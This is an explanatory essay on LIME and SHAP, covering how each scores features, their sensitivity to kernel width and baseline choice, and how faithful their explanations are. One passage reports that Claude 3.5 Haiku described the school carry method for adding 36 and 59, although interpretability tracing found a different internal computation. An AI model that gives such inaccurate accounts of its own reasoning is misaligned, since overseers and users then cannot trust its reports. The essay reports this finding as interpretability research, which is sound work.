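# LIME and SHAP as explanations of black-box models, and how their faithfulness compares with gradient and causal methods

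## Explaining a single prediction of a model one cannot read

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their general form, both methods feed the model many altered copies of one input, record how the output changes, and use the results to give each part of the input a score. Neither requires knowing how the model computes its output, so the same procedure works on a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial service that returns only its answers.

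A black-box model is one that an investigator can query for outputs but whose inner workings the investigator does not read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term covers two kinds of model. Some are kept secret by the companies that own them. Others are too complicated for any person to follow, even if every number in them is open to inspection. A large neural network with public weights is a black box only in the second sense, so methods that examine its internals can still be applied.

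A feature is one part of the input that gets its own score, such as a column in a table, a word or a patch of an image. It need not be a unit that the model works with. An image classifier may take in three colour values for every pixel, but a separate score for each value would be unreadable, so LIME scores contiguous patches of similar pixels instead. Scores for patches cannot explain every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the tint covers the whole picture rather than particular patches.

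A feature attribution is a list of numbers, each meant to measure one feature's contribution to a single prediction. In the opening example of the LIME paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, the absence of fatigue gets a negative score, and a doctor can compare the list with what she already knows about flu.

### What people want explanations for

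Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two decisions that an explanation might inform: whether to act on a particular prediction, and whether to use the model at all. Test accuracy is the usual basis for the second decision, but it can mislead badly. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version they trained on cleaned-up data scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages, so test accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse there.

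Attributions succeed most easily in debugging. The LIME paper describes a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training and validation data. No accuracy figure from those data would reveal that a model relied on the ID, but an attribution with "patient ID" near the top would.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people catch a bad model. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, then showed the same pictures again with LIME's explanations, which correctly pointed to the snow. After seeing the explanations, the number of students who trusted the model fell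 from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for part of the change, and the flaw was very easy to see.

A third motive is to find out whether a model relies on a feature it should not use, such as race or gender, which is sometimes a legal matter. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people in the European Union who are harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation of it. Faithfulness to the model matters more here than in debugging. An engineer who investigates snow because of a wrong attribution loses an afternoon, but a court that sees no score for race may wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.

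All these examples concern local explanations, which cover one prediction or the inputs close to it. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across the whole range of inputs it is likely to receive. The two can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a rare word may hardly matter to a spam filter overall, yet determine how the filter classifies the one message that contains it. LIME and SHAP are local methods. Ribeiro and colleagues build a rough global picture by explaining a handful of varied predictions, but the reader has to generalise from them.

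### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often conflating the two, and named Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as one example. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for her.

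*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, uses two extreme cases to distinguish faithful explanations from convincing ones. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody understand the model. If one instead asked people which features they would use for the task and gave them their own answers as the explanation of the model, they would find it entirely convincing, even though it had no connection with the model.

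Something close to the second case happens in practice. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, including how it adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. That is a sound way to add, but it is a wrong account of how this model got to 95, and a reader with only the text would have no reason to suspect it. Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation and can introduce artefacts, so the internal account is incomplete too, but the researchers did not find the school method in what they traced.

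Explanations made of scores and pictures can fail in the same way. Rudin reproduces two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look nearly identical, and either would pass as a good explanation if shown alone with the label "husky". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods for producing such maps gave results that did not depend on the model or its training data.

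An explanation can also predict a model's output very well while using a feature that the model does not. Rudin's example is a model that forecasts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a surrogate model (a simple model fitted to imitate the black box and read in its place) could reproduce most of the forecasts with a rule about race that the original does not contain. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that, conversely, an explanation that omits race and gender can lead law students to trust a model that uses both.

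Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since one that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, and that if it is wrong for one prediction in ten, nobody can rely on it for the prediction at hand. She recommends building models that people can read in the first place, which she argues often sacrifices little accuracy on tabular data with meaningful columns. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, but conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems more useful when no readable model is available, though an average faithfulness score does not answer Rudin's objection unless it also helps identify which explanations are wrong. Such measurement has not become routine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),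 a thesis on the subject, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody observes the model's decision process directly and the substitute tests rest on differing assumptions.

Accurate information can persuade people to follow a model without helping them understand it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting a pass for everyone. They divided 83 participants into three groups and gave each group a different amount of accurate but irrelevant detail. The group that saw everything, including charts of the candidate's record and profiles of similar candidates, followed the model 82.6% of the time, against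 69.5% for the others. No participant fully identified what drove the predictions. The researchers had deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the reliance on race and gender, so the experiment is not an argument against attributions and, if anything, shows what people miss without them.

The evidence on language models' written explanations is more mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Adding an argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.9% to 75.0%. For incorrect answers, the published rates imply a much smaller rise, from about 54% to 57%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". That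 claim is stronger than these numbers support, because the share of wrong answers among those participants accepted was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, small differences do not mean much.

### Fever, cough and a score of 2

Unfaithfulness is one reason to distrust an attribution. Another appears even when the model hides nothing. Lundberg and Lee used a tiny model in their user study, a sickness score that depends on two symptoms:

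| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

The patient in question has both symptoms and scores 2. How much did the fever contribute?

One way to measure a symptom's contribution is to remove it and see how the score changes. Removing only the fever raises the score from 2 to 5, so by this measure the fever contributed −3. Removing only the cough gives the same result. But removing both lowers the score from 2 to 0, so together they contributed +2, even though their separate contributions add up to −6.

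Starting from a healthy person gives another answer. Adding a fever raises the score from 0 to 5, a contribution of +5, and then adding the cough lowers it by 3. These contributions do sum to 2, but whichever symptom is added first gets +5 and the other gets −3, and nothing in the model determines the order. Because the model treats the two symptoms exactly alike, one could instead split the total evenly, giving each +1. SHAP gets the same result by averaging each symptom's contribution over the two orders.

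Each figure is the answer to a different sensible question. A nurse who wants to know how the score will change if the fever comes down while the cough persists needs the −3. Someone who wants to know how the score responds to a fever in an otherwise healthy person needs the +5, and someone who has to divide the final 2 points between two symptoms that affect the score in the same way will settle on +1. Studying the model more closely would not show which figure to use, because the table is the whole model. The figures differ because the effect of a fever depends on whether the patient also has a cough. If the score added one point per symptom, all three figures would be +1.

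Lundberg and Lee surveyed 30 people recruited online and reported that their answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods. The test assumes that a good explanation matches the one people give when they understand the model. This is a better standard than whether a heat map looks right to strangers. However, the test measures how people prefer to divide credit among a model's inputs, and an explanation in that form may not be useful to a patient's nurse.

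### Four kinds of evidence and the access they need

An investigator can study why a model gave an answer in four ways. A self-report is a language model's own explanation of its answer, and getting one requires only the ability to ask and read the reply. Perturbation, the approach of LIME and SHAP, means changing the input and measuring the change in the output, which requires repeated queries. Gradient methods calculate the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, which requires enough access to the model's internals to run the calculation. Internal intervention means altering a value inside the model partway through its computation and observing the effect on the output, which requires the ability to read and overwrite those values.

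The boundaries are less sharp than the list suggests. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for explaining language models. Its perturbation methods work both with services that return only text and with those that also return the probability of each piece of text. When probabilities are unavailable, the toolkit scores how similar each new reply is to the original. Outsiders can also examine a model's internals without having a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever internal analysis they like through an interface, while the developer prevents them from copying the parameters.

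Researchers with access to a model's internals can also test how it reaches an answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. Changing the city in the question would probably change the answer, but it would not show whether the model had worked out the state first or had memorised the answer. The researchers instead left the question unchanged and replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and Claude answered Sacramento.

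## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME imitates the black-box model near one input with a weighted sum of features. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a model may be too complicated for a sum to copy as a whole but simple enough close to a single input, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. LIME collects examples of the model's behaviour near the input, fits the sum to them, and reports each feature's coefficient as its score.

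### From one input to a list of scores

LIME first represents the input as a list of features, all marked as present. A perturbation is a copy of the input with some of those features removed. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. For example, if the features are patches of an image, the explanation can't express that a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

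How LIME switches a feature off depends on the type of data. In text, it deletes every occurrence of a word, so switching off "good" in a review that uses it ten times removes all ten (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). In images, Ribeiro and colleagues painted the patch grey. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) lists a black patch, a blurred copy and the patch's average colour as common choices, and each gives the model a different picture to classify.

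Tables need a less direct procedure because many models cannot take a row with a missing number. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles numerical columns. The software divides each column of a training set into four ranges that hold equal numbers of rows. A column counts as "on" if its value lies in the same range as the input's value, and as "off" otherwise. To make a perturbation, LIME picks a range at random for each column and draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that range, so even an "on" column usually holds a different number from the input. The resulting score therefore applies to a range such as "age between 37 and 48", not to a patient's exact age of 41. LIME also draws each column separately, so a perturbation can combine values that never occur together in real data.

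LIME then runs the model on each perturbation it has sampled. It samples at random because even twenty features have more than a million on/off patterns. The software draws 5,000 samples by default for text and tables. For a classifier, LIME records the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation. Running the model takes nearly all the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, Google's image classifier.

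Each perturbed copy of the input gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. An unchanged copy has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as D grows, faster when σ is smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested straight-line distance for images and, for text, cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate model g that makes this total as small as possible:

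Σ exp(−D²/σ²) · (f − g)² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the perturbations, and f and g are the outputs of the black box and the surrogate for each one. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a surrogate that uses at most K features and to infinity for any other, which makes K a hard limit on the length of the explanation. Testing every set of K features would take too long, so LIME approximates the search by selecting K features with Lasso, a kind of regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. It then refits those K features by weighted least squares, without Lasso's penalty. A feature missing from the final list may have had no effect, or it may have narrowly missed being selected.

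### The sickness score at different kernel widths

The sickness score from the previous section has only two features and so four on/off patterns, which means there is no need to sample. Its value is 2 for the patient, who has both symptoms, 5 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Let D² be the number of symptoms removed, drop the penalty Ω, and let the surrogate be a constant plus one coefficient for each symptom. The model treats the symptoms alike, so their coefficients are equal. With t = exp(1/σ²), least squares gives

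score of each symptom = 1 − 4(t − 1)/(t + 1)

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one symptom removed | Weight with both removed | Score of each symptom | Surrogate's output for the patient | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 4.00 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | +0.50 | 3.53 | 3% |
| 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.13 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.85 | 2.58 | 10% |
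| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −2.86 | 2.00 | 94% |

The last column gives the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for.

Tan and colleagues proved that weighting the perturbations in this way is equivalent to sampling copies in which each feature stays on, independently of the others, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), or 73% at σ = 1. The fever's LIME score is its average effect over these copies. Adding a fever lowers the model's score by 3 in the 73% of copies where the cough is present and raises it by 5 in the other 27%, so the average is −0.85.

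LIME's score is therefore a blend of two of the answers from the previous section, and the kernel width sets the proportions. As the kernel narrows, the score approaches −3, the effect of removing only the fever. With a very wide kernel, both situations count equally and the score is +1. The same holds for any number of features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that, with suitable weights, this regression gives either the effect of removing one feature from the full input or that feature's average effect over every combination of the others. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's ways of computing SHAP scores, uses the same regression with different weights.

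Analysts could all calculate correctly and still disagree about the fever's effect on this patient's score because they chose different values of σ. The fever would seem to raise the score at σ = 2, lower it at σ = 1, and have no effect at about σ = 1.40.

The surrogate's prediction can also differ from the model's output for the case it is meant to explain. With equal weights its constant is 2, so for this patient it predicts 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, although the model's output is 2. It is wrong by two points on all four patterns. The scores also depend on whether the surrogate includes a constant. The formula in the 2016 paper does not have one, and fitting the equally weighted surrogate without it would raise each symptom's score from +1 to about +2.33.

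Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this kind of failure, writing that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing the user the result, which would help here. A fit of 11% is a clear reason not to rely on the +1. The 0% fit at σ = 1.40 means that the surrogate has captured none of the model's behaviour, so its scores are not evidence that the symptoms are irrelevant. The 94% fit in the bottom row, at σ = 0.5, supports the score of −2.86 only as a description of small changes to this patient, because nearly all the weight falls on the patient and the two copies with one symptom removed, and the healthy person hardly counts.

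### No rule for choosing the width

*OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates the effect of kernel width in one dimension by plotting the curve y = x·sin(x) + 10 with LIME's straight line through the same point at several widths. With a narrow kernel, the line follows the curve near that point. A wide kernel also takes in bends further away, so the line may fit poorly near the point.

With real data, nobody can look at the curve. *BayLIME* (2020) describes the best available strategy as trying different settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense, and concedes that this invites error and bias. A user who adjusts the width until the explanation looks sensible is also selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still reported no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width. The choice matters on ordinary models, too.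 Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's score for the word "came" in one document against the width. The score was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

Making the kernel as narrow as possible can fail as a remedy, even though a model should look simpler the closer one gets. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) tested different kernel widths on a random forest trained to classify wines. At σ = 0.1, LIME gave every feature a score of zero. At 0.75, which the paper gives as the software's default, the explanation looked ordinary, and at 100 LIME ranked the features in a different order.

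The zeros seem to conflict with the sickness score, where a narrow kernel gave −3. Tan and colleagues trace them to LIME's software, which uses ridge regression and so adds a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients. Suppose LIME draws 5,000 perturbations of the sickness patient, so that about 1,250 of them lack only the fever. At σ = 0.25, the default for images, each of those copies has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and together they weigh about 0.00014. The penalty on a coefficient of 1 is 1. Shrinking the coefficient therefore reduces the sum of error and penalty far more than matching the copies does, and the fitted score is about −0.0004. A reader would conclude that the model ignores the fever, but the score is near zero because LIME gave the perturbed copies almost no weight.

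Tan and colleagues also question whether LIME's perturbations are local. In an image with 20 patches, even the smallest perturbation paints over a whole patch. If each patch is as likely to be off as on, a copy with at most one patch missing turns up about twice in 100,000 draws. A typical sample is missing about half the picture. LIME gives distant samples less weight, but this doesn't make up for the near samples it never drew.

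Gaudel and colleagues proposed drawing the samples close to the input, for instance by darkening patches slightly instead of blacking them out. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores of their version approach the gradient instead of falling to zero. They tested LIME and their version on a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) trained on Compas, a data set about predicting reoffending. Even at the width with the best average fit, LIME found only 52% of the features that mattered, while their version found all of them. The method does not work on text, because words have no equivalent of partial darkening. It is also of little use for decision trees, whose output changes only when the input crosses a threshold, because a small enough neighbourhood contains no change to measure.

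The best width also varies from one prediction to another. For a deep network that classifies the brightness curves of stars, Gaudel and colleagues found that the best-fitting width differed by a factor of 200 among three inputs.

### What LIME does with models that are already simple

One can also test LIME on a model simple enough that the right answer is known. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) did this mathematically for linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed number and add up the results. They analyzed a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data and assumed a large number of perturbations. Under these conditions, each feature's score is proportional to the model's partial derivative for that feature, which is the rate of change that gradient methods calculate. A feature that the model does not use has a derivative of zero, so its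 score is near zero.

But the factor of proportionality varies between features. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's examples, the model had ten features and computed 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. LIME correctly gave the other eight features scores near zero, but it scored the first at about 11.4 and the second at about −4.1, a nearly threefold difference in size for two features that mattered equally. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's score fell to zero but the first's did not. They concluded that users should not read too much into the size of the coefficients.

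Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyses weights much closer to those in the software, and it partly revises this result. For linear models, the kernel width no longer affects the scores. A real effect can still vanish, but now because of the number of ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a feature's score equals its coefficient in the model multiplied by the difference between the average value in the input's own range and the average over the other ranges. For example, suppose a column's values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input is just above zero. With four ranges, the input's range averages 2.5 and the others average about −0.8, so a coefficient of 10 produces a score of about 33. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one. That range averages 0, as do the other four combined, so the score is 0 whatever the coefficient.

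That zero is correct in one sense, because the score compares this range with the others, and a middling value pushes the output neither up nor down. But someone who wants to know whether the model uses the column would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

The same paper covers some non-linear models as well. One strength of LIME is that, for any model with bounded output, a feature the model never uses gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. The scores again depend on the width, though, and in a model of wine quality one feature's score changed sign as Garreau and von Luxburg varied it. They also found that, because LIME divides columns into ranges, two inputs that fall in the same range on every column get the same explanation, even if the model's outputs for them differ. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of a boundary can get quite different explanations. And because LIME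 measures distance by counting the columns whose range has changed, an input at the far end of a single column counts as close. A feature can therefore get a high score even when the model's output is flat around the input, because of a bump elsewhere that happens to line up with the input.

The results for text are more encouraging. Mardaoui and Garreau considered a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words large scores and all other words scores near zero. For a linear model, each word's score was close to 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its value in the input, so LIME ranked the words correctly. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the 1.36 for a very wide kernel, and it matched their experiments at the default width.

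### The experiments of 2016

Four years before this theory, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME experimentally against readable models. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to judge whether book and DVD reviews were positive, and limited each prediction to at most ten words so that they knew exactly which words mattered for each review. LIME, limited to ten words per explanation, recovered on average more than 90% of those words on both data sets and for both kinds of model. A method that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

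LIME did well in this direct but narrow test of faithfulness. Recall (the share of the important words that appear in the explanation) does not measure whether their scores have the right sign or size, where most of the problems occur according to the theory. The models were also about as simple as text classifiers get, and the 52% that Gaudel and colleagues measured on Compas shows that the figure does not hold even for every simple model.

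A second experiment gives evidence about LIME's faithfulness to models that people can't interpret directly. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each review, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. They then checked whether LIME's surrogate would have predicted the same result. LIME agreed with the model more often than three rival methods did for all four kinds of model they tried, including random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Unlike recall, this test depends on the sizes and signs of the scores, at least in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues presented it as a simulation of users deciding which predictions to trust, but no users took part, so it is better evidence about the surrogate than about people.

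Ribeiro and colleagues' other experiments tested whether explanations are useful. A user who wants to judge a whole model can read only a few explanations, so they devised a method called submodular pick to select them. It gives each feature an importance based on its scores across many explained predictions. It then chooses inputs one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most total importance from features not yet covered. It is therefore unlikely to pick two explanations that name the same words.

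Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared the two classifiers of Christian and atheist posts from the previous section. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw explanations of six posts, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and post-selection method was tested with 100 workers. Most chose correctly. LIME with submodular pick gave the best results, but the workers also did well with the simpler word-removal method. The experiment is good evidence that seeing which words a classifier relies on helps people judge it, but it gives less reason to prefer LIME's way of finding those words.

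Another group of workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten people each read ten explanations and crossed out words, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more for each of the 50 that followed, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. Accuracy on the web pages rose after about eleven minutes of human work per classifier. The workers had never seen those pages, so they could not have been tuning the classifier to them. With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 words. Explanations that named random words would be unlikely to produce such gains, so the result also indirectly supports LIME's faithfulness, at least in identifying words with a strong influence.

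In the husky and wolf study from the previous section, Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier to rely on snow, so they already knew that an explanation pointing to snow was correct. The study therefore measured what people do with a correct explanation, not how often LIME provides one.

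## How SHAP divides a prediction among its features

LIME's score for the fever can range from −3 to +1, depending on the kernel width. SHAP has no kernel width to set. It treats the prediction as the joint product of the features and divides it among them using a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

### Features as players in a game

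A cooperative game is a set of players together with a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every group S of players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The company can't divide the profit fairly by considering only what each employee would have produced alone, because some employees work better together and others hinder each other.

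In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available. Most models need a value for every feature, so the analyst has to choose values for the features outside S. For the sickness score, the natural choice is to treat symptoms outside S as absent. The baseline is then a healthy person, and v is 0 for no symptoms, 5 for fever alone, 5 for cough alone and 2 for both.

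A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which v changes when that feature joins, taken over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain feature i, and M is the number of features. The fraction is the share of the M! orderings of the features in which the members of S, and no other features, come before i. With three features, for example, the empty group has weight 1/3, each of the two groups of one has weight 1/6, and the group of two has weight 1/3. For any number of features, each group size has the same total weight.

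The two symptoms can be added in only two orders, so the formula gives each one ½ · 5 + ½ · (−3) = +1, and these values sum to the patient's sickness score of 2.

A less symmetrical game comes from one of Lundberg and Lee's user studies. Three men answer questions, and together they win $1 for each correct answer the best of them gives. One gets 5 right, another gets 4 and the last gets none, so they win $5. The man with 4 adds $4 if he arrives before the man with 5 and nothing if he arrives after, so his Shapley value is the average, $2. The man with 5 adds $5 or $1, which averages $3. The man with no correct answers never changes the total, so he gets nothing.

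### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee began with the form of the explanation rather than with a game. They considered explanations that are themselves small models of this kind:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME's surrogate has this form, and Lundberg and Lee showed that five other methods share it. They then required three properties. Local accuracy (also called completeness) means that φ₀ and the scores sum to the model's output for the input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a feature raises the output at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its score is no lower in the second.

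Their theorem states that Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties. Completeness alone rules out several of the earlier answers, because neither two scores of −3 nor two of +5 sum to 2, and LIME's equally weighted surrogate missed the patient's score because of its constant.

The theorem also needs a condition missing from the list, symmetry, which requires that two features with identical effects get identical scores. Without symmetry, a rule that always adds the fever before the cough is allowed, and it gives +5 and −3. Those scores sum to 2, an absent symptom would get zero, and increasing a symptom's effect could never lower its score, so the rule meets all three properties as Lundberg and Lee worded them. Shapley's own characterisation includes symmetry. Lundberg and Lee called it redundant in their setting, but the fixed-order rule is a counterexample. Hardly anyone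 would object to adding symmetry, but it means that the even split comes from a requirement of fairness and not from anything in the model.

The theorem also takes the value function as given. Using a different stand-in for an absent symptom defines a different game, with its own unique Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the choice of stand-in as often the most consequential modelling choice.

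The theorem assumes an additive explanation and identifies the one that has the required properties, but it does not show that any additive explanation describes the model well. For the sickness score, the SHAP values add up to 0 for a healthy person, 1 for either symptom alone and 2 for both, while the model's outputs are 0, 5, 5 and 2. Completeness guarantees a match when neither or both symptoms are present, but the SHAP total is off by 4 when only one is. Its squared errors sum to 32, compared with 18 for always guessing 3, the average of the four outputs. By the measure that gave LIME's equally weighted surrogate a fit of 11%, SHAP's fit is −78%.

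Negative fits also occur outside toy examples. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) chose Lasso regression over SHAP as their additive method for explaining language models because earlier tests had found SHAP much less faithful, with a fit below zero. Their measure weights every combination of present and absent words equally, which SHAP is not designed to do. Even so, predicting the model's output from SHAP values when half the words are missing may be less accurate than guessing a constant.

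### Where the −8 goes

The errors come from the way the two symptoms interact. Let u be 1 if the patient has a fever and v be 1 if the patient has a cough, and otherwise 0. The sickness score is then

5u + 5v − 8uv

Each symptom adds 5 points, and having both subtracts 8. Any value function can be written as a sum like this, with one term for each group of features, and the Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in its group. Each symptom therefore gets its own 5 plus half of the −8, for a total of +1.

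The 5 and the −8 cannot be recovered from the two scores of +1 alone, because the models u + v and 10u + 10v − 18uv give the same two scores. If this patient's fever comes down, the output falls by 1 in the model u + v, rises by 3 in the sickness model, and rises by 8 in the model 10u + 10v − 18uv.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly what the list of Shapley values leaves out. It splits the value function into an even part, which has the same value for any group of features as for all the features outside it, and an odd part, for which those two values are equal in size but opposite in sign. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the sickness score, "fever alone" and "cough alone" are such a pair, so only the difference between their outputs affects the Shapley values. If the model gave 500 for either symptom alone instead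 of 5, each would still get +1.

An interaction score supplies the missing term. For two features, it is the effect of both together minus the effects of each alone, here 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. When the model has other features, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over groups of them, much as the Shapley value averages the effect of a single feature.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the difference between additive and interaction scores with a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither is a positive word. An interaction score can assign the effect to the pair. They also altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from five people and pulling the lever would only strain the reader's muscles. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small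 OpenAI model from 2024, whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while the interaction method found a negative effect from the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be responding to the familiar form of the puzzle. The combination fits that explanation better than two separate scores for "trolley" do, although rewording the puzzle would have been a more direct test.

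### Kernel SHAP as LIME with other weights

The Shapley value formula requires evaluating every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP instead gets the values from LIME's regression, without the complexity penalty and with different weights.

To find the right weights, suppose the surrogate must match the model on the full input and on the baseline, and that all groups of the same size get the same weight. Take two features, i and j. Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared error to zero gives

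φᵢ − φⱼ = weighted average of [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ]

The average runs over all groups T that contain neither feature, and the weight of each T is the one the regression gives to groups with one more member. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives an average of the same differences, with weights proportional to 1/C(M − 2, |T|), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The regression therefore returns Shapley values if a group of s features has a weight proportional to 1/C(M − 2, s − 1). Since the scores must also add up to a fixed total, knowing the differences between them is enough to determine them all. Lundberg and Lee write the same weights as

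π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

This is infinite when s is 0 or M, which expresses the requirement that the surrogate match the model exactly at both ends.

In the two-symptom case, each single-symptom pattern has weight 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = ½. The constant must be 0 and the scores must sum to 2, so if the fever's score is a, the cough's is 2 − a. The regression minimises

½(5 − a)² + ½(5 − (2 − a))²

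The minimum is at a = 1, in agreement with the calculation from orders.

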